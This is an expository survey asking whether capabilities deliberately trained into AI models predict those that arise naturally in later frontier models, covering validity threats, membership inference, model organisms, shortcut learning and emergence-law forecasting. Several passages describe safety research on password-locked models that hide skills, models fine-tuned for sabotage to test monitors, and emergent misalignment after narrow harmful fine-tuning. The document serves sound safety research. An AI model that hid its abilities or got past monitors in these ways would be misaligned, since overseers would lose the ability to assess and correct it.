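# Whether capabilities deliberately trained into AI models resemble those that arise naturally in later frontier models

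## What is being compared, and what counts as resemblance

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers train them on very broad data, and many of their skills, such as translating between two languages or spotting a mistake in a computer program, appear without anyone specifically training for them. Researchers who study the risks of AI often do not want to wait for a worrying skill to appear this way, so they train it into an existing model and study the result as a stand-in for a later one. How much they can learn from the stand-in depends on how closely the deliberately trained skill resembles the same skill when it arises from general training.

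A *trained-in capability* is a skill a model has because someone trained it on that skill or on similar tasks. A *natural capability* is a skill that arises from general training that was not aimed at it. The *target model* is the later, general model that someone wants to make a forecast about.

### How a model gets its skills

A language model uses a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn text into probabilities for what comes next. Developers set those numbers in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI for lay readers, notes that the stages often overlap and that different developers sometimes carry them out.

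The first and largest stage is *pretraining*. The model receives text from a corpus and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment (a *token*). A training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. According to the documentation for the open model family *Olmo 3* (2025), pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. "Midtraining" on more specialised data used another 100 billion, less than 2% of the pretraining total. The next stage, which lets the model handle longer texts, used 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size.

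The finished model then goes through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, and *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model produces attempts and the training program adjusts it towards those that score well. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes the official sequence for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller model in the same family: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, a round of RL on mathematics and on following instructions, and a last round on mathematics alone.

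A model can acquire a skill at any of these points. The skill may be a by-product of pretraining, as when the corpus happens to contain a lot of code and the model learns to program, or it may come from a late stage that targeted it, as the last round of OLMo 2's training targeted mathematics. Improvements in capability increasingly come from these later refinements, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the international report. This is one reason it is hard to call any frontier skill purely natural. Fine-tuning can also bring out a *latent capability*, a skill that the model already had but did not show under ordinary prompting. *Elicitation* means using prompting, tools or training to make a model show the most it can do.

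One reason to train a dangerous skill into a model is early warning. If today's general models fail at a task every time, a forecaster cannot tell from their scores of zero how close they are to succeeding. A model with some targeted training may score above zero, which gives the forecaster data to use. Another reason is to find the upper limit of misuse. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download and fine-tune it, so a developer who tests only the released version may miss what a determined criminal could get out of it. A third reason is to test safeguards, because checking whether a monitoring system detects skilled sabotage requires a model that is skilled at sabotage.

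### Five senses of resemblance

Suppose that in 2026 a laboratory fine-tunes a model to find security holes in C programs, and that a general model from 2028 can find them too. If each finds 40 of 100 holes planted by examiners, the two match in *level of performance*. *Timing* is a separate comparison, covering when general models first do better than chance at the task (their *emergence point*) and when they reach a given score. If the laboratory had predicted in 2026 that general models would find 40 holes by the end of that year, it would have been right about the level but wrong about the date.

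*Breadth of transfer* is how far the skill extends beyond the training tasks. For example, the general model may also find vulnerabilities in web applications written in Python, where the specialist finds none. *Internal mechanism* is how the model performs the task. The general model might track a user's input through the program, while the specialist reacts to the names of a few functions known to be unsafe. The specialist's method would be a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the training tasks but fails where the general skill would succeed. *Side effects* are whatever else the training changed. For example, the specialist may have become worse at ordinary conversation or more likely to comply with harmful requests.

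Two models can resemble each other in one sense and differ in another. On a test made up of C programs full of well-known unsafe functions, a model that uses the shortcut scores as well as one that does real analysis. Banaei and colleagues measured a similar case, though it concerns traces of documents and not skills. They re-ran the midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B with extra documents inserted at known points, and compared the result with the developer's own run, which used otherwise identical data. They measured a document's trace as the rise in the log probability that the model gave to its tokens. Documents inserted during the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates left an initial trace of 0.0843, of which 21% survived to the end of the run. Documents inserted after update 20,000 left an initial trace of 0.0217, of which 82% survived. Multiplying these figures gives a final trace of about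 0.018 for both groups. Anyone who tested only the finished model would therefore conclude that early and late exposure have the same effect, and would miss that the early documents had an initial effect almost four times as large, most of which faded.

### Proxy treatments and four kinds of validity

The most useful general account of what can go wrong when researchers study one kind of training in place of another comes from König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. They treat research on large models as a problem of causal inference. Let ψ be a training recipe (the architecture, the data, everything the developer controls), *a* a change to the recipe, which they call the treatment, and *y* an outcome such as a test score. The effect of the treatment is the expected difference it makes under that recipe:

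τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where y(∅) is the outcome if the recipe stays as it was. The ideal experiment trains the model many times with the change and many times without, and compares. Nobody can afford this at the frontier, so researchers substitute something cheaper, and König and colleagues sort the resulting dangers into four.

*Statistical validity* means that the estimate is reliable given limited, noisy data. A difference of two planted holes between two models may be luck. *Internal validity* means that the treatment caused the difference. If the specialist came from a newer base model than its comparison, the base model may have caused it instead. *External validity* means that a real effect in one recipe also holds in the recipe of interest. Formally, τ(a, y; ψ′) must equal τ(a, y; ψ), where ψ′ is the recipe in the experiment and ψ is the recipe of interest. *Construct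 validity* means that the experiment manipulates and measures what the question is about. When a researcher replaces the treatment *a* with a cheaper one, a′, τ(a′, y; ψ) must equal τ(a, y; ψ). König and colleagues call a′ a *proxy treatment*, and their leading example is fine-tuning in place of pretraining.

They argue that proxy treatments do not affect statistical or internal validity, so a fine-tuning experiment can be sound in both respects and still answer the wrong question. They cite Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, who fine-tuned many published models on test-relevant data so that they could compare them fairly. The technique is powerful, but it changes the question from how pretraining affects a capability to how readily a model adapts to the test.

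One can describe the target model as today's recipe plus much more general training. Targeted fine-tuning is then a proxy for that extra training, and how well it serves as one is a question of construct validity. But the target model will probably also differ in its architecture, data and RL, so even a real effect in today's model may not carry over, which is a problem of external validity. Forecasters accept both problems because, as König and colleagues note, nobody can, by definition, study an emergent behaviour in ordinary scaled-down models below the threshold at which it appears. Training the skill in lets forecasters study it below that threshold, but it changes the treatment from general training to targeted fine-tuning.

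### A documented case: privacy leakage

Their paper's clearest example of a misleading proxy treatment concerns privacy. In a *membership inference* attack, the attacker uses the probabilities a model assigns to a document's words to guess whether the document was in its training data. Researchers cannot retrain a pretrained model with and without each document to measure this leakage, so many instead fine-tune a model on documents they choose, usually in several passes, and attack that model. König and colleagues argue that this overstates the leakage, because pretraining typically uses each document once and the model forgets much of the early data.

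Attacks are usually measured by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random training document above a random one from outside the training data; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that attacks on pretrained models barely beat guessing in most settings, and attributed this partly to very large datasets and few passes over them. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, had more success with fine-tuning data. They attacked an open model, Pythia 2.8B, with whole collections of Wikipedia documents. For pretraining data, the AUC was 0.65 with 500 documents per collection. After they fine-tuned the model with four passes over Wikipedia documents that its developers had held out, the AUC exceeded 0.9 with only 100 documents per collection.

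That comparison changes the quantity of data, how recently the model saw it, and the number of passes all at once. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, come closer to isolating the number of passes. They trained one small model once through a dataset and another of the same design twice through half of it, so that both processed the same amount of text. The AUC was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second. The second model's AUC was 0.628 after its first pass, so halving the dataset made almost no difference. Banaei and colleagues varied repetition directly, inserting scientific papers one, two, four or eight times. An attack that wrongly flags 1% of outside documents caught 6%, 14%, 41% and 79% of the inserted papers, respectively. The trend is hard to dispute, though the percentages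 are rough because there were only about 100 pairs of papers at each level of repetition, and the attacker could compare against the developer's own run, which no real attacker could do.

Repetition is one reason for the overstatement, and the order of the stages is probably another. Fine-tuning comes late, so little or no later training overwrites what the model memorised, whereas most pretraining data is followed by trillions more tokens. The size of the error depends on the training recipe. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes evidence that fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save money, may reduce memorisation. The error also depends on the measure, because a model can leak more on one test and not on another. In Hayes and colleagues' two-pass experiment, the AUC rose, but the attack was no better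 at identifying training documents when false alarms had to be very rare. On another model, 713 of the 1,000 documents their attack ranked highest were training data, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them with meaningful probability.

Researchers studying a skill such as hacking can make the same kind of error by substituting fine-tuning for pretraining and measuring an effect that has the same name but a different size. But the error may not go in the same direction. Repeated passes help a model remember its training documents, and a study of memory tests it on those documents. A dangerous skill has to work on tasks the model has never seen, and repeated training on a small dataset could teach the model a shortcut where broad training would have taught it the general skill. So the privacy case is good evidence that fine-tuning can be a bad proxy for pretraining,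 but poor evidence that it always gives an overestimate.

### Three types of model organism

AI researchers use the term *model organism* for a model they have deliberately trained to have a property they want to study. The term comes from biology, where its meaning is rather different. In *Model Organisms*, a book on the philosophy of biology, Ankeny and Leonelli define model organisms as non-human species, such as the mouse or the fruit fly, that biologists study extensively in the hope that the findings will apply to other species, especially humans. That hope rests on common descent, because related species share genes and patterns of development. Even so, they write, extrapolating from one species to another needs empirical support in each case. Two AI models with similar training recipes have something like a shared ancestry. But a model with a trained-in capability departs from the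 ordinary recipe in exactly the respect being studied, which makes the need for case-by-case support more pressing.

Which support it needs depends on what the model organism is for, and here a division into worst-case, natural and constructed types is helpful.

Researchers build a *worst-case* model organism to make a problem as hard as possible for a safety technique. For example, a password-locked model shows a skill only when the prompt contains a secret phrase, and evaluators try to bring the skill out without the phrase. Success supports confidence in the technique if there is good reason to think the real problem is easier, a claim that needs its own defense. The model organism doesn't have to closely resemble a model in which the problem arises naturally. A capability trained in to estimate the most harm misuse could do is also a worst case, and it serves its purpose as long as it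 is at least as strong as what an attacker could achieve.

To create a *natural* model organism, researchers make a plausible change to a realistic training process and see how the model behaves. For example, they have found that fine-tuning on narrow data can produce bad behaviour far outside the area the data covers. Such a result can show that a failure could arise in real training. Not finding the failure shows much less, since another realistic process might still produce it.

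Researchers make a *constructed* model organism by optimising directly for the property that interests them, with a method no developer would use in practice. For example, they might train a model on false documents to give it a false belief. Most capabilities trained in for early warning are of this type, which depends most on resemblance because the researcher wants to learn about the real case from an artificial one. That inference is stronger if several teams build the same property by independent methods and find the same thing, since a quirk of one method is unlikely to recur in the others. It also helps to check for unintended damage, which has turned up in some released model organisms.

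### What a forecast has to specify

A forecast based on a trained-in capability is an *overestimate* if it is too high or too early for the target model, and an *underestimate* if it is too low or too late. Both terms are ambiguous until the forecaster has settled four things.

A forecast has to specify a test and a pass mark for the skill. "Can hack" is too vague, as "leaks data" was above. The forecast also has to describe the target model, since the best general model from any developer is a different target from the next model in one family. If the forecast is about a model with no special training in the skill, a specialized model's success does not prove it wrong. Finally, the forecast needs a date. A forecaster may prefer to give an amount of general training, but then a separate estimate has to convert that amount into a calendar year, and either part can be wrong without the other.

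Elicitation effort is the easiest of the four to forget. Suppose the fine-tuned model of 2026 had good tools and a hundred attempts at each program, while the general model of 2028 had a plain prompt and one attempt. If the general model scored lower, the forecast would look too high, but the difference in help might explain the entire shortfall. A fair comparison requires giving both models similar help, or stating in advance how much help the target model will get.

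Some claims are conditional even though they sound like forecasts. "With this much fine-tuning, a criminal could make this model find 40 holes" describes what somebody could do, and it stays true even if no general model ever finds 40 without that fine-tuning. It becomes a forecast about general models only when someone adds that ordinary training will produce the same ability, and by when.

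## Theoretical reasons to expect resemblance or difference

Whether ordinary training is likely to produce something like a deliberately trained capability depends on what the deliberate training did. It may have *surfaced* a capability the model already had, *sped up* learning that further general training would have brought anyway, or *installed* a separate, narrow skill that general training would not produce in that form. One round of fine-tuning can do some of each.

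### Surfacing a skill the model already has

On the surfacing account, a pretrained model has many latent capabilities, and fine-tuning mostly changes which of them it uses. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why a few examples can be enough to make this change. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could correctly answer "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One example of the desired kind of answer rules out the alternatives, and the model can then do other sums because it already knew how to add.

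They also propose a way to tell surfacing from teaching. Train the model on *n* examples one at a time, and before each update record its loss ℓ, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Then subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, L_test(θ*), from each of these and add up the differences:

EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)]

Here θᵢ₋₁ stands for the parameters just before example *i*, and EDL, the excess description length, is the amount of generally useful information the model took from the data. Suppose there are ten examples and the finished model's average loss is 1 bit. A model that already had the skill might have a loss of 5 bits on the first example and 1 bit on each of the other nine, for an EDL of 4 bits. A model that had to learn the skill might have losses of 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, for an EDL of 26 bits. Both models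 start and end with the same loss, so testing them only before and after training could not show which one already had the skill.

Some experiments fit the surfacing account well. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, which is very little room for a new skill. But part of the gain may have come from learning the expected answer format, which takes little information and can raise scores substantially. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), fine-tuning on 1,000 examples gave a model reasoning scores on a par with OpenAI's o1-preview. The paper draws the stronger conclusion that no later training can elicit a capability that pretraining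 never supplied.

If the surfacing account is right and fine-tuning brings out a skill the model already has, later general models should show that skill over the same range of tasks with little or no special training, once better prompts or ordinary fine-tuning bring it out. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models long after their release. A forecaster who treats the fine-tuned model as a preview of the distant future will therefore tend to underestimate the next general model, which will probably have more of the skill. The main exception is a target model from which nobody brings the skill out, since it could score below the forecast on a plain test.

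### Speeding up what scale would bring

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a reason why general training would reach the skill at all, which is missing from the speeding-up account. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, which a model learns in order of how often they help to predict the training text. If so, a model learns a rarely useful skill late, such as exploiting an obscure kind of software flaw. Fine-tuning on examples of that skill makes it useful more often, so the model learns it sooner.

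It is hard to say how much earlier a skill appears when a model is deliberately trained on it. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency in the training data, ten times as much relevant data cuts that time to a tenth. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that this relation makes sense only for the simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent, and proposes a "domino" model in which some skills start to develop only when others are complete. The inverse relation and the domino model would give forecasters different estimates of how much general training is equivalent to a given amount of fine-tuning data.

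The order in which models acquire capabilities would be of little use for forecasting if it differed from model to model. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared this order across open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using versions saved during training. They tested 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word into capitals, and 38 that chained simple tasks together, such as translating a word and then reversing it. For each model, they recorded when it first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The order was much the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, where 1 would be an identical order. Chained tasks mostly came after their components. But the agreement disappeared when they instead recorded when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score. The tasks are also far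 simpler than the capabilities that risk forecasts cover, and a stable order in pretraining does not show that fine-tuning follows the same order.

If the account holds, later general models should acquire the skill in much the same form as the specialist, which mainly acquired it sooner. A forecast based on the specialist would then be about right on the skill's level and breadth, but could be wrong about its timing. A forecaster who expects the skill in the next ordinary model will predict it too early if they don't allow for the general training that fine-tuning replaced. Experiments can measure whether fine-tuning moves the emergence point by a regular amount.

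A forecast based on a deliberately trained model can also be too low, because training a capability early may skip the simpler skills it depends on. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) trained small networks on strings of 64 zeros and ones, each accompanied by four switches. Each switch had its own four positions in the string. With one switch on, the network had to judge whether the number of ones at that switch's positions was odd or even. With all four on, it had to do the same for all 16 positions together. None of the 40 networks trained only on the 16-position task had learned it after two billion examples. Of 40 networks also trained on the four simpler tasks, 27 learned it, typically within 200 million examples. Those networks probably worked out the four small answers first and combined them.

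Anyone who trained only on the hard task would have concluded that the networks could not learn it, but broader training made it learnable. The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and note that narrow training works well in many areas, such as self-driving cars. The networks were also trained from scratch, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model that may already have the simple skills. The result is therefore most relevant to dangerous tasks whose component skills today's models still lack.

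### Installing a separate skill

Sometimes fine-tuning clearly adds a skill. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a small open model, Qwen3-4B, never fully solved any of a family of puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After staged reinforcement learning on 742 of the puzzles, it solved all 100 reserved for testing. This is hard to explain as surfacing an existing skill, unless the skill was so latent that 128 attempts per puzzle never revealed it. The result doesn't show whether a later general model would learn to solve the puzzles in the same way, or at all.

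If targeted training installs a separate skill, a specialist model's score is weak evidence about later general models. Some of them may fail at tasks the specialist could do, while others may acquire the skill by another route and use it much more widely. Forecasts based on the specialist will then tend to overestimate how well, or how soon, general models will perform on tests that resemble its training data. They may also underestimate how broadly general models can use the skill, if the forecaster assumes that these models will fail wherever the specialist failed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives one reason to take this possibility seriously. It found that narrow fine-tuning left such strong biases inside models that simple tools could identify the training topic, and it warns that these models may be unrealistic stand-ins for more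 broadly trained ones.

The debate over whether training surfaces existing capabilities or installs new ones has focused mostly on RL for reasoning. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If RL raises pass@1 but the original model does as well with many attempts, then RL probably made existing solutions more frequent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a small mathematics model that got 29 school-level problems wrong before RL and right after it. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29, with a pass@1 of 0.235. This test may overstate the original model's ability on problems with short numerical answers, since some of the 64 attempts may have reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. In a longer run with a constant learning rate, accuracy under lenient marking also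 rose from 0.300 to 0.408, which the paper counts as a modest real gain in reasoning.

A theoretical argument also supports the surfacing side. RL of this kind learns from successful attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem the model never solves. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a formal version, in which no algorithm of this family can make progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answer. But the limit depends on what the model can do at that point in training, which can change as it learns from easier problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard RL has this limit but argues that training on problems in a well-chosen order overcomes it.

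*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, found that about two thirds of the mathematics and code studies it cites mainly emphasise better pass@1, while about a third report an expanded range of solvable problems. This count doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning surfaces existing capabilities or installs new ones, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the question as debated in October 2026. The difference may be one of degree. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a model as it learned the code numbers of medical terms and found that latent knowledge in the pretrained model helped to predict how fast it learned each one.

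### Why narrow data may teach a shortcut

The general argument for expecting a difference is that a small, uniform dataset can fit several rules, so the model may not learn the intended one. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: shape (the intended rule), the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and location. The network learned to use location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects.

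Varied data expose shortcuts, and fine-tuning data often have little variety. In the picture example, a few stars at the top left would have exposed the location rule, but another thousand pictures with the same layout would not have, because they fit the rule as well as the first ones did. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to find bugs could do well on its training data by recognising the names of a few unsafe functions. A pretraining corpus also contains programs that use those functions safely, reports of bugs that involve none of them, and discussions of how to fix both kinds of bug. A model that knew only the names would predict much of that text badly, so pretraining pushes it towards a better rule.

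This supports the installing account and suggests an overestimate on any test that resembles the training data. But broad training differs from this in degree, not in kind. Geirhos and colleagues stress that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. Despite broad pretraining, the early language model BERT relied on the presence of the word "not" to judge arguments with better-than-chance accuracy. A natural capability can be a shortcut too, so a forecaster who assumes that the target model has the real skill may be comparing two shortcuts.

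A more serious objection is that the star-and-moon network started with no knowledge. For a pretrained model, the easiest rule to adopt may be a general one that it already has. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (ICLR 2026) studied models that became harmful in many unrelated settings after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. A narrow solution, harmful only in the training domain, existed, but the researchers had to add a penalty to the training to get it. The general solution fitted the data better and was more robust to small disturbances. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model returned to the general solution, according to a summary on the AI Alignment Forum, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*.

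That experiment tested a behaviour, and a model may need only a small change to become generally harmful, whereas hacking skill requires a lot of knowledge. The result still undermines the inference that a model trained on narrow data will learn a narrow rule. A model probably relies on shortcuts more often when it has no general skill to draw on, which is also when forecasters most want to train that skill into it.

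### Why capable models may converge

If broad training data rule out enough bad solutions, the solutions that different models learn should be similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that the representations of different neural networks, meaning the lists of numbers by which they encode inputs internally, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper gives three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, which leaves less room for variety.

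Their main measure of similarity counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours in one model are also its nearest neighbours in another. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Language models that were better at predicting text were also more similar to vision models, even though the two had learned from different kinds of data. If today's models and their successors share representations, a skill trained into a model now has much the same building blocks as the skill that develops later. That would favour the surfacing and speeding-up accounts.

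The hypothesis gives less reason to expect resemblance in deliberately trained skills than in natural ones, though. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, and say that special-purpose systems may do better with shortcuts. Consistent with this, they found that CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, resembled language models less after fine-tuning on a standard image classification task. The similarity between language and vision models was also small, at most 0.16 on a scale up to 1, and they leave open whether that counts as strong.

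Since then the dispute has been mostly about measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. Representing each input with more numbers produces more accidental similarity. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper pair has many more chances of a lucky match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that one model's representation of an item was compared with the other's representation of a different item, and counted only similarity above the level that remained after shuffling. With this correction, the trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared, but the agreement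 about which items are nearest neighbours remained.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for picking the best layer may have removed the trend, so overall convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) takes a middle position. It presents evidence that models increasingly agree on the wider pattern of relations between inputs, but much less on exact distances.

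*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which may matter more for forecasts of skill, compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and concluded that they represent inputs similarly but reason differently. Untrained models with random parameters were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), though the size of that gap may be unreliable because Gröger and colleagues found the similarity measure to be inflated. The distinction between representation and reasoning is still sound. For example, a model that reacts to function names and one that analyses the program could both represent two similar programs as similar. Convergence therefore makes shared representations likely, but models may or may not use them in the same way.

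### An illustrative task with four components

Suppose that breaking into a company's network takes four component skills: finding a flaw, writing a program that exploits it, moving from one machine to the next, and avoiding detection. The numbers here are invented. A model succeeds at each step with some probability, the steps are independent, and the attack needs all four, so its chance of success is the product:

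P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

| Starting levels | What training changes | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.3, three at 0.9 | Narrow training lifts the weak one to 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| All four at 0.5 | Narrow training lifts one to 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| All four at 0.5 | General progress lifts all four to 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Narrow training looks powerful when only one component is missing, but it achieves little when all four are mediocre. If each component succeeds half the time, raising one to 0.9 increases the attack's chance of success from 0.06 to 0.11, a factor of 1.8. General progress that raises all four to 0.9 increases it to 0.66, a factor of about 10.5. A forecaster who saw only the rise to 0.11 might conclude that the attack was years away, which would badly understate what general progress could do. General models would match the specialist's 0.11 once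 all four components reached 0.58, well below the specialist's 0.9 on its trained component.

The single weak component can produce the opposite error. If general training never improves that component, perhaps because developers remove the relevant text from the corpus, a general model cannot exceed 0.30 even if the other three components are perfect. A forecast of 0.66 based on the specialist would then be more than double the true value.

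This argument assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, and real ones often don't. Some companies are badly defended throughout, so a model that gets past one step there will probably get past the rest. In the extreme case, all four steps succeed at the same half of companies, and the attack works 50% of the time instead of 6%. Raising one step's success rate to 90% then adds nothing, because the other three still fail at the other half of companies, while general progress across all four steps can raise the attack's success rate from 50% to 90%. Narrow training still understates the effect of general progress, but a forecaster has less reason to think the danger is remote.

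The product is also too low if one skill can replace another, as when a stolen password makes it unnecessary to exploit a flaw. Training on one component can also change the others. It may improve them if they share knowledge, or it may damage them, and even a small amount of damage can matter. For example, if raising one component from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers each of the other three from 0.5 to 0.4, the chance of success falls slightly, from 0.063 to 0.058.

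## Fine-tuning small models to predict what larger ones will do

If fine-tuning speeds up learning that more general training would have brought anyway, it should shift the point at which a skill emerges by a predictable amount. A forecaster could then use fine-tuned models to estimate the point at which the skill will emerge without fine-tuning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They asked whether a forecaster who has only models that score at chance on a task can predict how good a model must be to do the task with *few-shot prompting* (a few solved examples in the prompt).

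Snell and colleagues measured how good a model is by its *pretraining loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the next token. Lower is better. They used loss instead of size because models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on the study's tasks. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in *nats*, and even a small drop can take a much larger model. In Meta's LLaMA 2 family, the 13-billion-parameter model had a loss of 1.675 and the 34-billion-parameter model had 1.575, so a drop of 0.1 nats took about 2.6 times as many parameters.

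### The emergence law

OpenLLaMA is an open reproduction of Meta's original LLaMA models. Its first version has models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters (3B, 7B and 13B), each trained on about a trillion tokens. The developers published *checkpoints*, copies of each model saved during training, so a single training run provides models ranging from poor to good.

Snell and colleagues tested these checkpoints on four standard benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GSM8K (school math word problems), CommonsenseQA (questions that need everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). With few-shot prompting, the 3B checkpoints scored at or near chance on all four, while the 7B and 13B models rose above chance before training ended. The researchers could therefore make a forecast using only the 3B checkpoints and check it against the larger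 models.

For each benchmark they fine-tuned between six and nine of the 3B checkpoints, using the full training set and random subsets of it, often as small as a few hundred examples. The fine-tuned checkpoints followed the same pattern as prompted models: performance stayed flat up to a certain loss and then improved steadily. But the improvement began at a higher loss, in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further in that direction. Two formulas describe this. The first gives performance on the task:

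Perf = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss and E is the emergence point. While L is above E the model is too weak, the middle term is zero, and performance stays at the floor B. Once L falls below E, performance rises in a straight line with slope A. The second formula is the *emergence law*, which describes how the emergence point depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

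E(D) = k × (log D)ᵃ + C

C is the emergence point for a single example, since log 1 is zero. k sets how strongly extra data moves the emergence point, and *a* sets whether the shift from each tenfold increase in data stays the same, grows or shrinks. Snell and colleagues substituted the second formula into the first and fitted A, B, k, *a* and C together, giving the smallest datasets the most weight. To get a forecast for prompting, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt, which treats five examples in a prompt like five fine-tuning examples.

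They also let the floor rise after fine-tuning, because a model can learn trivial patterns from the data. On GSM8K, a model that always gives the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6% without doing any mathematics.

Suppose that k = 0.05, *a* = 1 and C = 1.75 (invented values), with natural logarithms:

| Examples (D) | log D | Emergence point (E) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.83 |
| 148 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
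| 1,000 | 6.91 | 2.10 |

A model with a loss of 2.0 fails when prompted with five examples, because the skill appears under prompting only at a loss of 1.83. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raises the emergence point to 2.10, well above the model's loss, so the model can do the task. The skill first appears when 0.05 × log D equals 0.25, which makes D about 148 examples. To do the task from a prompt alone, the model would need more general training to lower its loss by 0.17 nats. At the rate loss falls with model size in LLaMA 2, that means roughly five times as many parameters. The forecaster infers the 1.83 threshold from fine-tuned models, seeing the skill appear at a few hundred examples in one checkpoint and at a thousand in a weaker one, then extending the curve down to five.

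### How accurate the forecasts were

All four forecasts came within 0.1 nats of the true emergence point, which met Snell and colleagues' criterion for success. They estimated the true point from the prompted scores of all three model sizes.

| Benchmark | True emergence point | Forecast | 90% interval | Reach in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.814 | 1.855 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 4.3× |
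| GSM8K | 1.984 | 2.006 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 3.9× |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.827 | 1.830 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.9× |
| CoLA | 1.833 | 1.769 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 2.3× |

The forecast is the best-fitting value, while the interval comes from a separate sampling procedure, so the forecast can fall just outside the interval. A forecast with too high a loss is too early, because it places the skill in a weaker model. Three of the forecasts were slightly early and the one for CoLA was late. They show no consistent bias in either direction, though four cases could hardly reveal one. The 90% intervals did worse than the forecasts, and missed the true value on MMLU and CoLA.

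The last column shows how far ahead the method could predict. Snell and colleagues withheld the best 3B checkpoints and fitted the law to the rest. They then compared the computing power (*compute*) used to train the best remaining checkpoint with that used to train the earliest model that had the skill when prompted. At best, they could predict a skill from models trained with about a quarter of the necessary compute. They contrast this with OpenAI's reported prediction of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, on a task where smaller models had already started to improve.

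The margin of error allowed for a successful prediction is wide compared with how far ahead these predictions reach. If 0.1 nats corresponds to roughly a 2.6-fold difference in scale, as it did in LLaMA 2, a forecaster looking only twice the compute ahead could often succeed by guessing that the skill will appear soon. The results on MMLU and GSM8K are therefore better evidence than those on CommonsenseQA and CoLA.

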